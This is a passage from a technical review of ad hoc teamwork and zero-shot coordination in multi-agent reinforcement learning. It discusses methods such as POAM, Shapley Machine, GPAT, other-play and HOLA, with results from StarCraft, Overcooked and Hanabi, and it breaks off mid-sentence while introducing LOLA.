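### Results on predator-prey and StarCraft

Caroline Wang and colleagues tested POAM on five tasks. In predator-prey, three predators score whenever at least two of them touch the prey. The other four tasks are battles from the video game StarCraft II, with a maximum score of 20. In three of these, marines fight a slightly larger group of marines (5 against 6, 8 against 9, and 10 against 11). In the fourth, three Stalkers fight five Zealots.

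The uncontrolled teammates came from five teams, each trained by a different standard algorithm. There were also three kinds of agent for comparison:

- agents trained in the same way as POAM but without the encoder and decoders
- an agent trained as the only controlled member of its team, then copied as often as needed
- agents trained only with their own team, of which the paper reports the best

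POAM had the highest final score on three of the five tasks: predator-prey, 5 against 6, and Stalkers against Zealots. On 8 against 9 and 10 against 11, the agents without teammate modelling reached about the same score but took longer. Caroline Wang and colleagues point out that the encoder only processes observations the agent already has. Given enough training, a policy with its own memory can learn to respond to the same clues.

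The encoder learned to recognise teammates. Late in training, its predictions became more accurate during each episode as it received more data on their behaviour. It predicted uncontrolled agents better than controlled ones, which were still changing as they learned. But part of POAM's performance came from training the critic on data from uncontrolled agents as well as controlled ones. In the two tasks where Caroline Wang and colleagues tested this, it considerably improved both POAM and the agents without teammate modelling.

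Copying an agent that had trained alone gave uneven results. In the battle of 10 against 11, these agents averaged 15.9 when they shared a team with others, but 12.2 when they made up the whole team. With three Stalkers, a full team of copies scored 20.2, slightly more than the mixed-team average of 19.1. Averaged over the kinds of teammate, POAM did better than the copies when the team had more than one controlled agent, and about equally well when it had one.

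Caroline Wang and colleagues also tested POAM with unseen teammates from new training runs of the same five algorithms. Agents with and without teammate modelling both scored lower than with familiar teammates. POAM kept a clear lead on the three tasks where it had been ahead, and a smaller one on the two large battles. It was also generally ahead when they trained it with teams from three of the algorithms and tested it with teams from the other two.

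### How varied the teammates were

In these tests, all the uncontrolled members of a team came from the same trained group. The evaluation procedure combines N agents from one team with M − N from another. Jianhong Wang and colleagues, who use the same tasks and teammates, also describe drawing one of the five groups for each episode.

This makes the inference much easier than the size of the team suggests. Nine uncontrolled teammates of five possible kinds give nearly two million joint types, but POAM's training covered only the five in which all nine are of the same kind, so identifying one teammate's kind identifies the rest. The teammates can also already cooperate with one another, so the controlled agents have to fit in with one established group rather than with several strangers.

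GPL's tests had smaller teams but drew each teammate's type independently, so a team of five could include four different types of teammate. All of these types had appeared in GPL's training. No experiment described here combines a large team, independently drawn types and teammates from outside the training set.

The choice of tasks also favours methods that recognise teammates. Caroline Wang and colleagues kept tasks where teams that mixed agents from different training runs cooperated noticeably worse than teams that had trained together. They left out at least four others where the difference was too small. This was reasonable, because a method for handling conventions can only be tested on tasks where conventions matter. But the results may not apply to tasks where most competent agents already work well together.

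### Why larger battles are not a clean test of team size

It would be natural to conclude from POAM's results that teammate modelling becomes less useful as teams grow, because it raised the final score with three or five agents and not with eight or ten. But the larger battles differ in other ways too. The enemy outnumbers the team by 20% in 5 against 6, by 12.5% in 8 against 9 and by 10% in 10 against 11. Agents from different teams also cooperate much better in the larger battles, as the scores for agents trained by MAPPO, one of the five algorithms, show:

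| Battle | MAPPO agents with their own team | MAPPO agents mixed with other algorithms' agents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 against 6 | 18.8 | 9.8 |
| 8 against 9 | 19.8 | 14.7 |
| 10 against 11 | 19.9 | 17.1 |

The other algorithms' agents show a similar pattern. In the smallest battle, playing with strangers lowers the score by about half, so an agent that recognises them has much to gain. In the largest, it lowers the score by less than three points out of 20. Perhaps one badly coordinated marine matters less among ten than among five, or the large battle needs less coordination. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary the number of teammates while keeping the difficulty and the harm from mismatched conventions about the same.

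### Giving each agent its share of the credit

Under POAM, every controlled agent learns from the same team reward. In a team of ten, the reward may rise because of what nine agents did, even if the tenth did something useless. *Shapley Machine* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) modifies POAM to give each agent credit for its own contribution.

It uses the *Shapley value*, a standard way to divide a group's earnings. A member's Shapley value is the average amount they add to the earnings when members join one at a time, taken over all possible joining orders. For example, suppose A would earn 2 alone, B would earn 4 alone, and together they would earn 10. A adds 2 if it joins first and 6 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 4. B adds 4 if it joins first and 8 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 6.

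Calculating this directly requires the earnings of every possible subgroup. Jianhong Wang and colleagues instead build on a theorem that only the Shapley value has three properties:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the team's total.
- Symmetry: members who contribute equally get equal shares.
- Additivity: a member's share of two games combined is the sum of its shares of each.

They change the training procedure so that the critic's value for each agent should have these properties. They argue that POAM already satisfies symmetry, because agents of the same type with the same teammates get the same estimates.

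For efficiency, they replace the team reward R_t with an individual reward for each agent i:

R_(t,i) = R_t − α Σ_(j≠i) (V_j(s_t) − γV_j(s_(t+1)))

V_j is the critic's estimate of agent j's share of the future reward. If this estimate drops from one step to the next, j has presumably just received part of that share. The formula therefore subtracts what the other agents seem to have contributed and credits the rest to agent i. The procedure also penalises the critic when the agents' values do not add up to the team's value.

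The theory sets α to 1, but the experiments used 0.01 (0.002 for the battle of 5 against 6) because the critic's early estimates are unreliable and a large correction could disrupt learning. Each agent's reward was therefore close to the full team reward. The proof that the method learns Shapley values applies to an ideal version, not to the agents in the experiments.

For additivity, Shapley Machine changes how far ahead the critic looks. A critic can learn by comparing its estimate with the rewards over the next n steps plus its estimate for the state reached after them. POAM averages these comparisons for every n up to the end of the episode. Shapley Machine averages them only up to m steps, where m is the number of possible subgroups (7 for three agents and 31 for five). The link between subgroups and time steps is an assumption, based on the argument that estimates become noisier with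 both larger groups and longer stretches of time.

Shapley Machine scored higher than POAM on predator-prey, the 5-against-6 battle, and Stalkers against Zealots, but only matched it on the two larger battles. A version with neither the individual rewards nor the penalty still beat POAM on the three smaller tasks, so some of the gain came from looking fewer steps ahead. The exact number of steps may not matter much, since stopping after 20 worked as well as stopping after 31 in the 5-against-6 battle.

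The method has problems with larger teams. Each agent's reward depends on the estimated values of all the others, so errors in these estimates accumulate. Training was unstable with eight and ten agents until Jianhong Wang and colleagues limited how much the critic could change at a time. The number of subgroups also soon exceeds the number of steps in an episode. Eight agents have 255 subgroups and episodes of 120 steps, and ten agents have 1,023 subgroups and episodes of 150 steps. In these battles, Shapley Machine looks ahead to the end of the episode, as POAM does.

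### Which properties help with unseen teammates

Jianhong Wang and colleagues later proposed an axiomatic framework that treats the three properties as separate design choices. A Shapley Machine has all three, and a Banzhaf Machine drops efficiency, so its agents learn from the full team reward. The framework replaces additivity with linearity, a slightly stronger property that leads to the same limit on the critic's lookahead. They applied both designs to POAM and to the agents without teammate modelling.

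With familiar kinds of teammate, at least one of the two designs usually improved on the original method. Results with unseen teammates were less consistent. The Shapley version of POAM did best on every task except 10 against 11 when the teammates came from new training runs of familiar algorithms, but the Banzhaf version was usually as good or better when they came from unfamiliar algorithms. Having the agents' values add up therefore seemed to help with new conventions but not with new kinds of teammate. The margins of error were wide because each result averages over teams with different numbers of controlled agents.

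For 8 against 9, there are 255 subgroups, so the episode's 120 steps are less than half of what the theory requires. The paper treats the number of steps and subgroups as nearly equal because it uses 127, the number of subgroups for seven agents. The theory is therefore essentially untested in teams of eight or more.

The experiments with large teams suggest that teammate modelling can improve stability. Limiting the critic's changes made the Shapley version of POAM more stable in the large battles, but the same version without teammate modelling remained unstable. Jianhong Wang and colleagues suggest that the critic needs information about who the teammates are to estimate everyone's value, although they did not test this explanation separately.

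They also measured how the number of unfamiliar teammates affects training by allowing up to two, three or four uncontrolled teammates in the battle of 5 against 6. Estimates of the team's value varied more when the limit was higher, as one would expect if the critic has more combinations to learn, but the difference disappeared by the end of training.

### Combining old policies without identifying the new team

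Nigam, Parikh and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination in Ad Hoc Teams*, tried to avoid identifying teammates altogether. Their method, GPAT, first trains a separate policy for the ego agent with each of several teams. It also learns a value function Q_i for each policy, which estimates how well the ego agent will do if it takes a given action and then follows policy i. When it meets a new team, the ego agent considers all of these policies at every step and takes the action with the highest value under any of them:

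action = argmax_a max_i Q_i(s, a)

The ego agent can therefore use one policy for part of a task and another for the rest. A theorem guarantees that this rule does at least as well as every policy in the library when only the rewards change. The guarantee does not apply here because new teammates behave differently, which changes what happens after each of the ego agent's actions.

The main danger is that the ego agent relies on help that its old teammates would have given. Suppose a policy was trained with a teammate that collected all the yellow objects. Its value function counts those objects as future reward, even if the new teammate ignores them. GPAT reduces this error with *difference rewards*, which credit the ego agent only for its own contribution. After each step, GPAT subtracts from the team's reward the average reward the team would have received if the ego agent had acted at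 random and its teammates had done the same things. If the ego agent picks up an object worth 1, and a random action would have picked it up a quarter of the time, its difference reward is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If a teammate picks it up, the ego agent's difference reward is 1 − 1 = 0.

Nigam and colleagues compared GPAT with a single policy trained with all the old teams, and with the best individual policy from the library. The second comparison shows how well an ego agent could do if it identified the most similar old team perfectly and then used the matching policy. These are the scores as a percentage of what an agent achieved by training directly with the new team:

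| Task | Agents in team | GPAT | One policy trained with all old teams | Best policy in the library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, half of the learned skills useful | 2 | 96% | 74% | 80% |
| Foraging, all of the learned skills useful | 2 | 95% | 82% | 77% |
| Foraging, none of the learned skills useful | 2 | 70% | 81% | 77% |
| Predator-prey | 3 | 87% | 82% | 82% |
| Overcooked | 2 | 36% | 5% | 2% |

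In the first foraging test, the ego agent had learned to collect orange and yellow objects with one teammate, and red and yellow objects with another. The new teammate collected yellow objects, so the ego agent had to collect both orange and red ones, which required combining skills from the two policies it had learned. Even if it had correctly identified the most similar old teammate, the policy learned with that teammate would have given it only one of these skills. Without difference rewards, GPAT's score in the second foraging test fell from 95% to 82%, partly because the ego agent kept using one policy after it had collected all the objects that policy was good for.

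GPAT did worse than both alternatives when the library contained no relevant skill. It cannot detect that its old policies do not suit the new team, and it does not learn during play.

Predator-prey was the only task with more than one teammate, and GPAT's lead there was about four percentage points, much smaller than in the foraging tests it won. As with the StarCraft battles, the task changed along with the size of the team, so the smaller lead does not show that GPAT works less well with more teammates. The JaxAHT benchmark cannot test this either, because its tasks have only one teammate.

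GPAT has a computational advantage in larger teams. The ego agent chooses an action by comparing one value for each combination of a policy and one of its own actions, however many teammates it has. With ten policies and five actions, it compares 50 values in a team of three or a team of ten. But a library that covers what the ego agent may need to do is harder to build for a larger team, because more teammates can divide the work in more ways and leave different parts of it to the ego agent. Nigam and colleagues used two old teams in each predator-prey and foraging test, and chose them so that their overlap with the new team varied across tests. A designer who does not know the new team in advance cannot choose old teams this way.

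## Simulations of agents trained with varied partners or without arbitrary conventions

GPAT chooses among old policies during a game. Other methods settle on one policy beforehand and use it with every team, without explicitly identifying the partners. Some train the ego agent to avoid arbitrary conventions, so it needs no prior agreement with its partners. Others train it with many different partners in the hope that new ones will resemble them. Researchers developed both approaches mainly for pairs but have since tested several versions in larger teams.

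### Choices that need no agreement

In the lever game of Hu and colleagues, players score only if they all pull the same lever. Nine identical levers pay 1 and one distinct lever pays 0.9. Strangers do best with the distinct lever, because n players choosing at random among the other nine would all match with probability (1/9)^(n−1). The distinct lever is therefore better for two strangers if it pays more than about 0.11 and for five if it pays more than about 0.00015, so its advantage grows with team size.

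This depends on all players having to pull the same lever. If the team scored whenever any two players matched, five players choosing at random among the nine ordinary levers would succeed 74% of the time, and seven would succeed 96%. Seven strangers would then do better with the ordinary levers than with the one that pays 0.9.

Other-play looks for a policy π that maximizes

the average of J(π_1, φ(π_2)) over all relabellings φ

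where π_1 and π_2 are the two players' parts of the policy, and each φ renames things in a way that leaves the rules and scores unchanged. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine equal levers, so always pulling the third lever averages 1/9 and pulling the distinct lever averages 0.9. In a larger team, each partner would get its own relabelling.

Hu and colleagues tested the method in Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players. Players see everyone's cards except their own. Together they try to lay out the cards of each of five colours in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends one of eight shared tokens to tell another player which of their cards have a certain colour or number. The game ends if the team plays three wrong cards.

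There are 120 ways to rename the five colours without changing the game. Only the differences between players' names for the colours matter, which leaves 120 cases with two players and more than 207 million with five. The training program draws relabellings at random and can sample only a tiny fraction of the five-player cases, but that may be enough, since a policy that treats all colours alike works under every relabelling.

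In two-player games, agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 24.0 with their training partners and only 2.5 in cross-play, where they were paired with agents from other runs. Other-play raised the cross-play score to 15.3 and left the score with training partners almost unchanged. When the agents also practised predicting which of their own cards they could play, the cross-play score was 17.7 without other-play and 22.1 with it.

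Some private conventions survive relabelling. One other-play agent used a hint about any colour to tell its partner to play the fifth card. The rule doesn't depend on which colour the agent names, so shuffling the colours doesn't discourage it.

### Ties between equally good policies

Other-play can also have several optimal policies that don't work together. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a two-round lever game. In each round, two players each choose one of two levers, gaining 1 if they match and losing 1 if they don't. They see each other's first choice before the second round.

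The players cannot coordinate in the first round, so they match half the time. If they match, they can guarantee another match by both repeating their choice or both switching. If they don't match, they have to guess again. Both rules earn 0.5 on average, and other-play does not favor either. But if one player repeats and the other switches, they always fail to match after an initial match, and their average score is −0.5. In the experiments, some runs of other-play learned to repeat and others learned to switch. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the same problem may explain why other-play agents in Hanabi scored over 8 points less with partners they hadn't trained with than with their training partners.

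Treutlein and colleagues' remedy is a tie-breaking function that assigns every policy a number. Each designer trains up to 32 policies with other-play and keeps the one with the highest number. They prove that this is optimal for the problem as they formalise it, in which designers can agree on an algorithm but not on names for things in the game. However, the function comes from a neural network with random weights that all the designers must share, so it is itself an arbitrary convention. They therefore conclude that the formal problem does not capture the aim of zero-shot coordination, and propose letting designers share general ideas but not code, parameters or random seeds.

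Larger teams can have more of these ties. Suppose three players must all choose the same lever. In the first round, either all three choose the same lever or two choose one and the third chooses the other. Either result makes the levers distinguishable, so the team can be sure of matching in the second round, which a pair can do only after an initial match. The players can all go to the more popular lever or all go to the less popular one, and they can follow a different rule after a unanimous round than after a split, so there are four equally good policies. With five players there are eight, and with ten there are 32. If each player comes from a different training run and is equally likely to have learned either rule for the situation that arises, they all agree with probability 1/2 in a pair, 1/4 in a team of three and 1/16 in a team of five.

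Players can also be interchangeable, so a convention such as "after a mismatch, everyone copies player 1" works only if everyone agrees who player 1 is. Hu and colleagues' version of other-play does not rule out such conventions, so Treutlein and colleagues extended it to relabel players as well as actions. Their tie-breaking function averages over every order of the players. A pair has 2 possible orders, a team of five has 120 and a team of ten has more than 3.6 million, although a program can estimate the average from a sample.

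Someone also has to find the symmetries, which Treutlein and colleagues note is as hard in general as deciding whether two networks are identical apart from the names of their points. A complete description of a game gets longer with more players, because it has to cover every joint action. In Hanabi, the designers could see that the colours were interchangeable, but in a task with ten robots of slightly different kinds, it may not be obvious which differences matter.

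### Training with a population of partners

Population training, as in Fictitious Co-Play, needs no list of symmetries, but it can fail in the lever game. Agents trained by self-play each settle on one of the nine levers that pay 1. Treutlein and colleagues point out that the best response to a population of such agents is to pull one of those nine levers, which matches a new partner 1/9 of the time. The 0.9 lever would earn nothing because none of these agents pulls it, and adding more partners of the same kind doesn't help. Hu and colleagues tried population training in Hanabi, and it did not produce high cross-play scores.

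With several partners, the designer also has to choose which to put together. A population of 12 policies can form 78 groups of two, 364 groups of three and 1,365 groups of four, if a policy may appear more than once in a group. In 10,000 training games, the ego agent would meet each policy about 833 times if it had one partner per game, but each group of four only about seven times if it had four. Having few games with each group matters less if the right response to a group combines the right responses to its members, as when each partner looks after its own part of a kitchen, and more if one partner changes how the ego agent should respond to another.

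Recent work has focused on making training partners more varied or more useful. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) lists several methods that generate new partners from a learned model of behaviour. It also lists E3T, which needs no population of partners because it forms a partner by mixing the ego agent's policy with random actions. But *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* reports that greater variety often fails to produce reliable cooperation with new partners. Its method creates variants of the task in which some states are off limits, so that the ego agent experiences many kinds of imperfect teamwork.

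### Overcooked with two, three and five players

N-XPlay, a method by Abderezaei and colleagues, extends population training to larger teams in Overcooked, a game in which players prepare and deliver meals within a time limit. As with POAM, the designer may control several members of the team. In a team of N, N − X agents share the policy being trained, and the program draws the other X independently from a population of partners. The agents being trained therefore practise with copies of themselves and with outsiders in the same game.

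Abderezaei and colleagues built a small population of 12 policies by training four agents through self-play and saving each at three stages, with high, medium and low scores. Because the 12 come from only four training runs, they may share conventions, and the number of distinct ways of organising a kitchen may be closer to four.

They trained these versions:

| Players | Agents sharing the trained policy | Partners drawn from the population |
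|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 1 | 1 or 2 |
| 5 | 4, 2 or 1 | 1, 3 or 4 |

They then compared N-XPlay agents with agents trained only by self-play, in teams with varying numbers of strangers. With two players, the self-play agents did better when both players came from the same training. When one was a stranger, the self-play agents got worse, and N-XPlay did better than them on two of the kitchen layouts. With three players, the N-XPlay version trained with one outsider did best with one stranger, and the version trained with two did best with two.

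With five players, the self-play agents still did better on average than N-XPlay when one teammate was a stranger. N-XPlay did better only when at least three of the five were strangers. This is probably because four agents who work well together can run the kitchen without much help from the fifth, whereas a single stranger makes up half of a two-player team.

The comparison used the best version of N-XPlay for each case. A designer who did not know how many strangers to expect would have to choose a version in advance and might do worse than these results suggest.

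The kitchen layout also mattered. In No Counter Space, where players could work independently, self-play outscored N-XPlay however many strangers were on the team. N-XPlay did better in five-player kitchens that required more coordination. The layouts differed between team sizes, so the experiment can't separate the effect of team size from that of layout. Both methods scored lower as strangers made up more of the team. N-XPlay reduced that loss, but it was compared only with self-play, so the results don't show how close it came to a best response.

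### Groups that cannot be judged in pairs

Testing every pair of policies in a population may not show which larger groups work well. Suppose an evader is in a room with three exits. Pursuers A, B and C each guard a different exit, and D guards the same exit as A. Every pair leaves at least one exit open, so the evader escapes and every pair scores 0. A, B and C together catch the evader, but A, B and D do not, because they leave C's exit open.

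Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Robot Open Adaptive Teaming Across Unseen Environments, Partners, and Scales*, therefore record scores for whole groups. Their method, HOLA, uses a *hypergraph*, which is like a network except that one link can join any number of points. Each point is a policy, and each link joins a group of policies and carries the average score that the group achieved. The training program then repeats these steps:

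1. It tests the newest policy in groups of various sizes and adds the scores to the hypergraph.
2. It calculates how much each policy contributes to the groups it belongs to.
3. It trains a new policy with partners from the population, choosing low contributors more often.
4. It stops when the new policy is among those that the others do best with, and adds it to the population.

For instance, if three policies have contributions of 6, 3 and 2, the program chooses them with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The ego agent therefore practices most with the partners that are hardest to work with.

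Testing groups is expensive. A population of 20 policies has 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and 15,504 groups of five.

Li and colleagues tested HOLA in pursuit games with drones and four-legged robots. The evaders moved twice as fast as the pursuers, who could rarely catch them without cooperating. In the fixed-team tests, one trained drone joined two partners drawn from four unfamiliar policies, and the three chased two evaders. HOLA succeeded in 82% of games, compared with 72% for Fictitious Co-Play and at most 40% for two methods that train a fixed team together.

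This lead almost disappeared when the obstacles were also in new places. HOLA succeeded in 44% of 150 games and the next best method in 42.7%, a difference of two games.

In the open-team tests, pursuers joined and left during the game. HOLA's simulated drones captured about 73% of evaders in a familiar type of layout and 85% in new ones, compared with 60% and 73% for self-play. Li and colleagues think the new layouts were easier because they had three obstacles instead of one, which gave the pursuers more places to corner an evader. HOLA's four-legged robots captured 57% and 63%, 6 to 10 percentage points more than the next best method.

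These results average over team sizes, so they do not show whether HOLA's advantage grows or shrinks as the number of pursuers increases. They also do not show how much the hypergraph contributed. Li and colleagues tried a version that chose partners by their average reward, and it did worse. But their formula for a policy's contribution gives each member an equal share of its group's score, so when all groups are the same size and each policy has been in the same number of groups, it ranks policies in the same order as their average group scores. A version of HOLA that scored only pairs would have been a more direct test, but they did not include one.

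The policies also ran on physical drones and four-legged robots without further training. External cameras tracked the robots' positions, and a central planner ran the policies and sent commands. Li and colleagues describe these runs as successful but give no success rates.

### Hanabi from two to five players

Hanabi allows a more direct comparison because its rules stay nearly the same as players are added. *Evaluating and Modelling Hanabi-Playing Agents* (2017) placed one agent among copies of another in games with two to five players. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) measured how well learning agents did in self-play at each size and found that hand-written strategies beat them, especially with three and five players.

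Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, tested three forms of population training with two and five players. TrajeDi favours partners whose games unfold differently, and MEP favours partners who vary their actions. Their own method, ScaPT, puts the whole population in one neural network with a separate final part for each partner, and penalises partners for valuing the same actions in the same situation. These are the scores with a population of five:

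| Method | Other runs of the same method, 2 players | Other runs of the same method, 5 players | Agents from ordinary self-play methods, 2 players | Agents from ordinary self-play methods, 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrajeDi | 16.0 | 9.9 | 14.1 | 8.4 |
| MEP | 20.1 | 9.5 | 15.6 | 8.8 |
| ScaPT | 20.8 | 11.1 | 16.0 | 11.4 |

Every score is lower with five players, in most cases by about 40% or more. Part of the drop may come from the game itself, since five players share eight hint tokens, the same number that two players share. Hui and colleagues give no five-player self-play scores, which would have shown how much. They also don't say how they divided the five seats between familiar and unfamiliar agents.

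Training with more partners helped up to a point. In the five-player game, ScaPT scored 6.2 when playing with ordinary self-play agents after training with two partners, 11.4 after training with five or eight, and 9.1 after training with 15. The other two methods also did best with eight. All the agents trained for the same number of rounds, so those with 15 partners had less practice with each, which may explain the decline. Computer memory also limited the number of partners, and on the same hardware the usual versions of TrajeDi and MEP had room for only one in the five-player game.

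R3D2, the agent in *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues, 2025), reads the state of the game as text, for instance which cards a teammate holds. The text has the same form for any number of players, so one agent can play in teams of every size. R3D2 trains only by self-play, yet in two-player games it did about as well with agents from other training runs as with itself. Sudhakar and colleagues think this is because the text looks almost the same when two colours are swapped, which makes it easier for the agent to treat colours alike.

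A gap opened between R3D2's self-play and cross-play scores as players were added. According to the summary in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026), its cross-play score fell from over 20 with two players to roughly 15 with five, while its self-play score with five was about 18. Some of the fall therefore seems to come from the harder game and the rest from unfamiliar partners. Sudhakar and colleagues explain that a larger team brings together more players who have not played together before. If any two agents had a 0.8 chance of being compatible, independently of other pairs, all ten pairs in a team of five would be compatible only 11% of the time.

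Sudhakar and colleagues also trained other-play agents for Hanabi with three, four and five players. These agents did well in self-play but poorly with agents from other runs, so the method's success in two-player Hanabi did not carry over to larger teams in this test. In the two-player tests, other-play agents from an earlier study also did worse with agents from other runs. The researchers suspect that some of those agents had not learned to treat the colours alike, and the same could be true of the agents in the larger teams.

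Ramesh and colleagues tested 17 language models at the same four team sizes. The best models' scores usually fell as players were added, but less steeply than R3D2's cross-play scores. Ramesh and colleagues take this as a sign that the language models cooperate more flexibly. But each team consisted of copies of one model, so R3D2's self-play scores are the fairer comparison, and they also fell less steeply than its cross-play scores. In a smaller test with mixed teams, one copy of Grok 3 Mini joined one to four copies of the weaker o4-mini. The mixed teams' average score lay between those of unmixed teams of each model, so mixing the models did not cause the kind of collapse seen in agents trained by self-play.

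### What cross-play tests miss

A high cross-play score may only mean that an algorithm produces agents that play alike from one run to the next. Off-belief learning teaches an agent to interpret past moves as if a fixed policy had made them, and it leads separate runs to nearly the same way of playing. In Hui and colleagues' two-player tests, agents trained by off-belief learning scored 23.8 with agents from other runs of the same algorithm, but 3.8 with agents from ordinary self-play methods.

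Tests with people can reveal the same weakness. Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to play with a self-play agent and an other-play agent. The self-play agent scored 21.0 in cross-play, where its partners were versions of itself trained from other random seeds, but it averaged only 9.2 with the club members, so its cross-play score was a poor guide to how well it would play with people. The other-play agent averaged 15.8 with the club members.

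Different random seeds may also be too mild a test even of a single algorithm, because two companies that both use other-play would write their own programs and make different technical choices. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested this with 22 versions of other-play that differed in details such as the type of neural network and how the learning rate changed. They trained each version with eight seeds in a cooperative game called Yokai, then dropped the 11 versions that played badly even with their own training partners. The remaining agents scored an average of 4.89 with agents from the same version and 4.85 with agents from different versions. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, so there was no sign of a gap.

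For other-play, then, comparing seeds seems to be a reasonable substitute for comparing separate programs. But the study covered one algorithm in one game, and one research group made all the versions by changing settings. Programs written by independent teams might differ more, because the teams could disagree about what the algorithm is supposed to do. The study also did not test partners trained by other algorithms, such as those that off-belief learning failed to work well with.

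Wolski and colleagues also found that cross-play scores tended to form clusters instead of spreading evenly, so an average from a few seeds can mislead. Clusters matter even more in larger teams, because the score for pairs does not determine the score for a larger team. Suppose a team succeeds only if all its members follow the same convention. If three-quarters of training runs learn one convention and the rest learn another, two agents drawn at random succeed 62.5% of the time, but five succeed only 24% of the time. If about 79% of runs learn one convention and each of the others learns a different one, two agents succeed just as often, but five succeed 31% of the time.

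A full test of five-player teams would also need separate results for different mixtures of agents. Five seats can be divided among training runs in seven ways. N-XPlay's results changed direction between one stranger and three, which a single average would have hidden.

The trained partners in these tests had all stopped learning before they met the ego agent. If they had kept learning, they might have dropped a convention that the ego agent didn't follow, or picked up a new one from a third player.

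## Simulations with several co-players that learn

An unfamiliar partner may be fixed, switching or learning. A *fixed* partner follows one unknown rule throughout, so the ego agent keeps gathering evidence about the same rule. A *switching* partner changes rules during the task for reasons unrelated to the ego agent, which can only try to adapt to the changes. A *learning* partner changes in response to what the others do, so the ego agent can influence its later behavior.

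Most ad hoc teamwork experiments use fixed partners, according to *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025).

### Teammates that switch behaviour

An ego agent that is nearly certain of a partner's type is slow to notice a switch. With the same two types, which step right with probability 0.8 and 0.2, the odds favour the first type by about a million to one after ten steps to the right. If the partner then switches types and steps left every time, the ego agent needs eleven steps before it considers the second type more likely. If it instead allows for a 5% chance of a switch at every step, its confidence in the first type levels off at about 98%, and two steps to the left are enough. But a single uncharacteristic step by a partner that hasn't switched then lowers its confidence to 78%.

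Switches, like random experiments, are more frequent in larger teams. If each partner has a 5% chance of switching at each step, at least one partner switches in 37% of steps in a team of ten. The ego agent can still keep a separate belief about each partner if they switch independently. If they all switch together, for instance from attack to defence, keeping separate beliefs wastes the evidence that one partner's switch gives about the others.

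*Ad Hoc Teamwork with Behavior Switching Agents* (Ravula, 2019) trained a neural network to detect when a teammate had switched type, so that the ego agent could then identify the new one. The network outperformed existing Bayesian detectors in a version of predator-prey. *Fast Teammate Adaptation in the Presence of Sudden Policy Change* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) studied teams in which the designer controls some of the agents and the others may change policy mid-episode. *PADiff* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generated the ego agent's actions with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it in steps. The model received predictions about the teammates to help it follow changes in their behaviour.

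An earlier method, PPAS, comes from *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Non-Stationary Teammates* (Santos, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021), part of GAIPS's *HOTSPOT* project on teams of people and robots. PPAS chooses the ego agent's actions with the help of predictions from policies learned for different types of teammate. Dodampegama and Sridharan (2023), in *Knowledge-based Reasoning and Learning under Partial Observability in Ad Hoc Teamwork*, compared it with two other methods in simulated soccer. PLASTIC keeps a Bayesian belief about which past teammates the new ones resemble and uses the matching policy. KAT, their own method, combines logical rules with quickly learned predictions. These were the shares of games in which the ego agent's team scored:

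| Game | PPAS | PLASTIC | KAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One teammate, two opponents | 80% | 80% | 79% |
| Three teammates, five opponents | 20% | 20% | 30% |

The number of opponents rose along with the number of teammates, so the drop does not show the effect of team size alone. The comparison also doesn't separate games in which a teammate switched behaviour from the others, so it can't show whether PPAS handles switches better than PLASTIC.

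For each agent, KAT scores several models, lowering a model's score whenever the agent does something the model did not predict. It then uses the highest-scoring model. Dodampegama and Sridharan tested this in FortAttack with two teammates and three attackers, each following a policy drawn at random. Choosing models this way raised the share of games won from 63% to 73% when the other agents followed familiar policies, and from 47% to 55% when they followed unfamiliar ones. Each figure comes from 150 games, so these gains are rough estimates.

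### Influencing a partner that adapts

In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) trained an ego agent to anticipate how its actions would change its partner's later behaviour. They used a version of Overcooked with three recipes, each needing one ingredient from each player. The players share a reward, cannot talk, and repeat the task several times. If they choose different recipes and both then switch, they may swap choices and fail again, so one has to keep its choice while the other switches to match.

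The training has three stages:

1. The designer writes several fixed policies by hand.
2. The program trains a set of partners, each with some of these fixed policies, so each partner learns to adapt to what it sees.
3. The program stops changing the partners' networks and trains the ego agent with one of them at a time, without telling it which.

The partners remember what the ego agent has done, so they still adapt during play. This exposes the ego agent to the results of both insisting on a recipe and giving way. Biswas and colleagues report that it learned both to wait and to take the initiative. It outperformed the comparison methods when paired with unfamiliar adaptive agents and in a study with 25 people. All of these games had two players.

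They also proved that this training does not produce private signals if the hand-written policies contain none, each stage uses at least two different partners, and some policy does as well as possible with all of them. An agent that learns the best policy then has no use for a signal that its partners don't understand.

The stages also determine who adapts to whom, which matters because no learning method can guarantee cooperation with every possible adaptive partner. Biswas and colleagues cite Loftin and Oliehoek's 2022 proof of this for repeated coordination games. With two adaptive partners, the stages would not determine how the partners adapt to each other. Each would have to respond to the other as well as to the ego agent, but neither would have trained with anyone who adapts. They could interfere with each other, like the two followers in Agmon and Stone's games.

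### Anticipating one learning step: LOLA

The partners in *NestRL* adapt from memory, but a co-player may also keep changing its policy through training. Convergence theorems describe where such learning can end, and in opponent shaping an agent tries to change that outcome. Researchers have mostly developed opponent shaping for *mixed-motive* games, where the players' interests partly conflict. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) distinguishes methods that build the co-player's next update into the agent's own learning rule from methods in which the agent learns from experience how its actions affect the co-player's learning.

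LOLA, or Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, belongs to the first group. Foerster and colleagues introduced it in 2018. Suppose player j's policy depends on adjustable numbers φ_j, and J_j is its expected payoff. A *naive learner* takes a small step in whichever direction would raise its payoff if nobody else changed:

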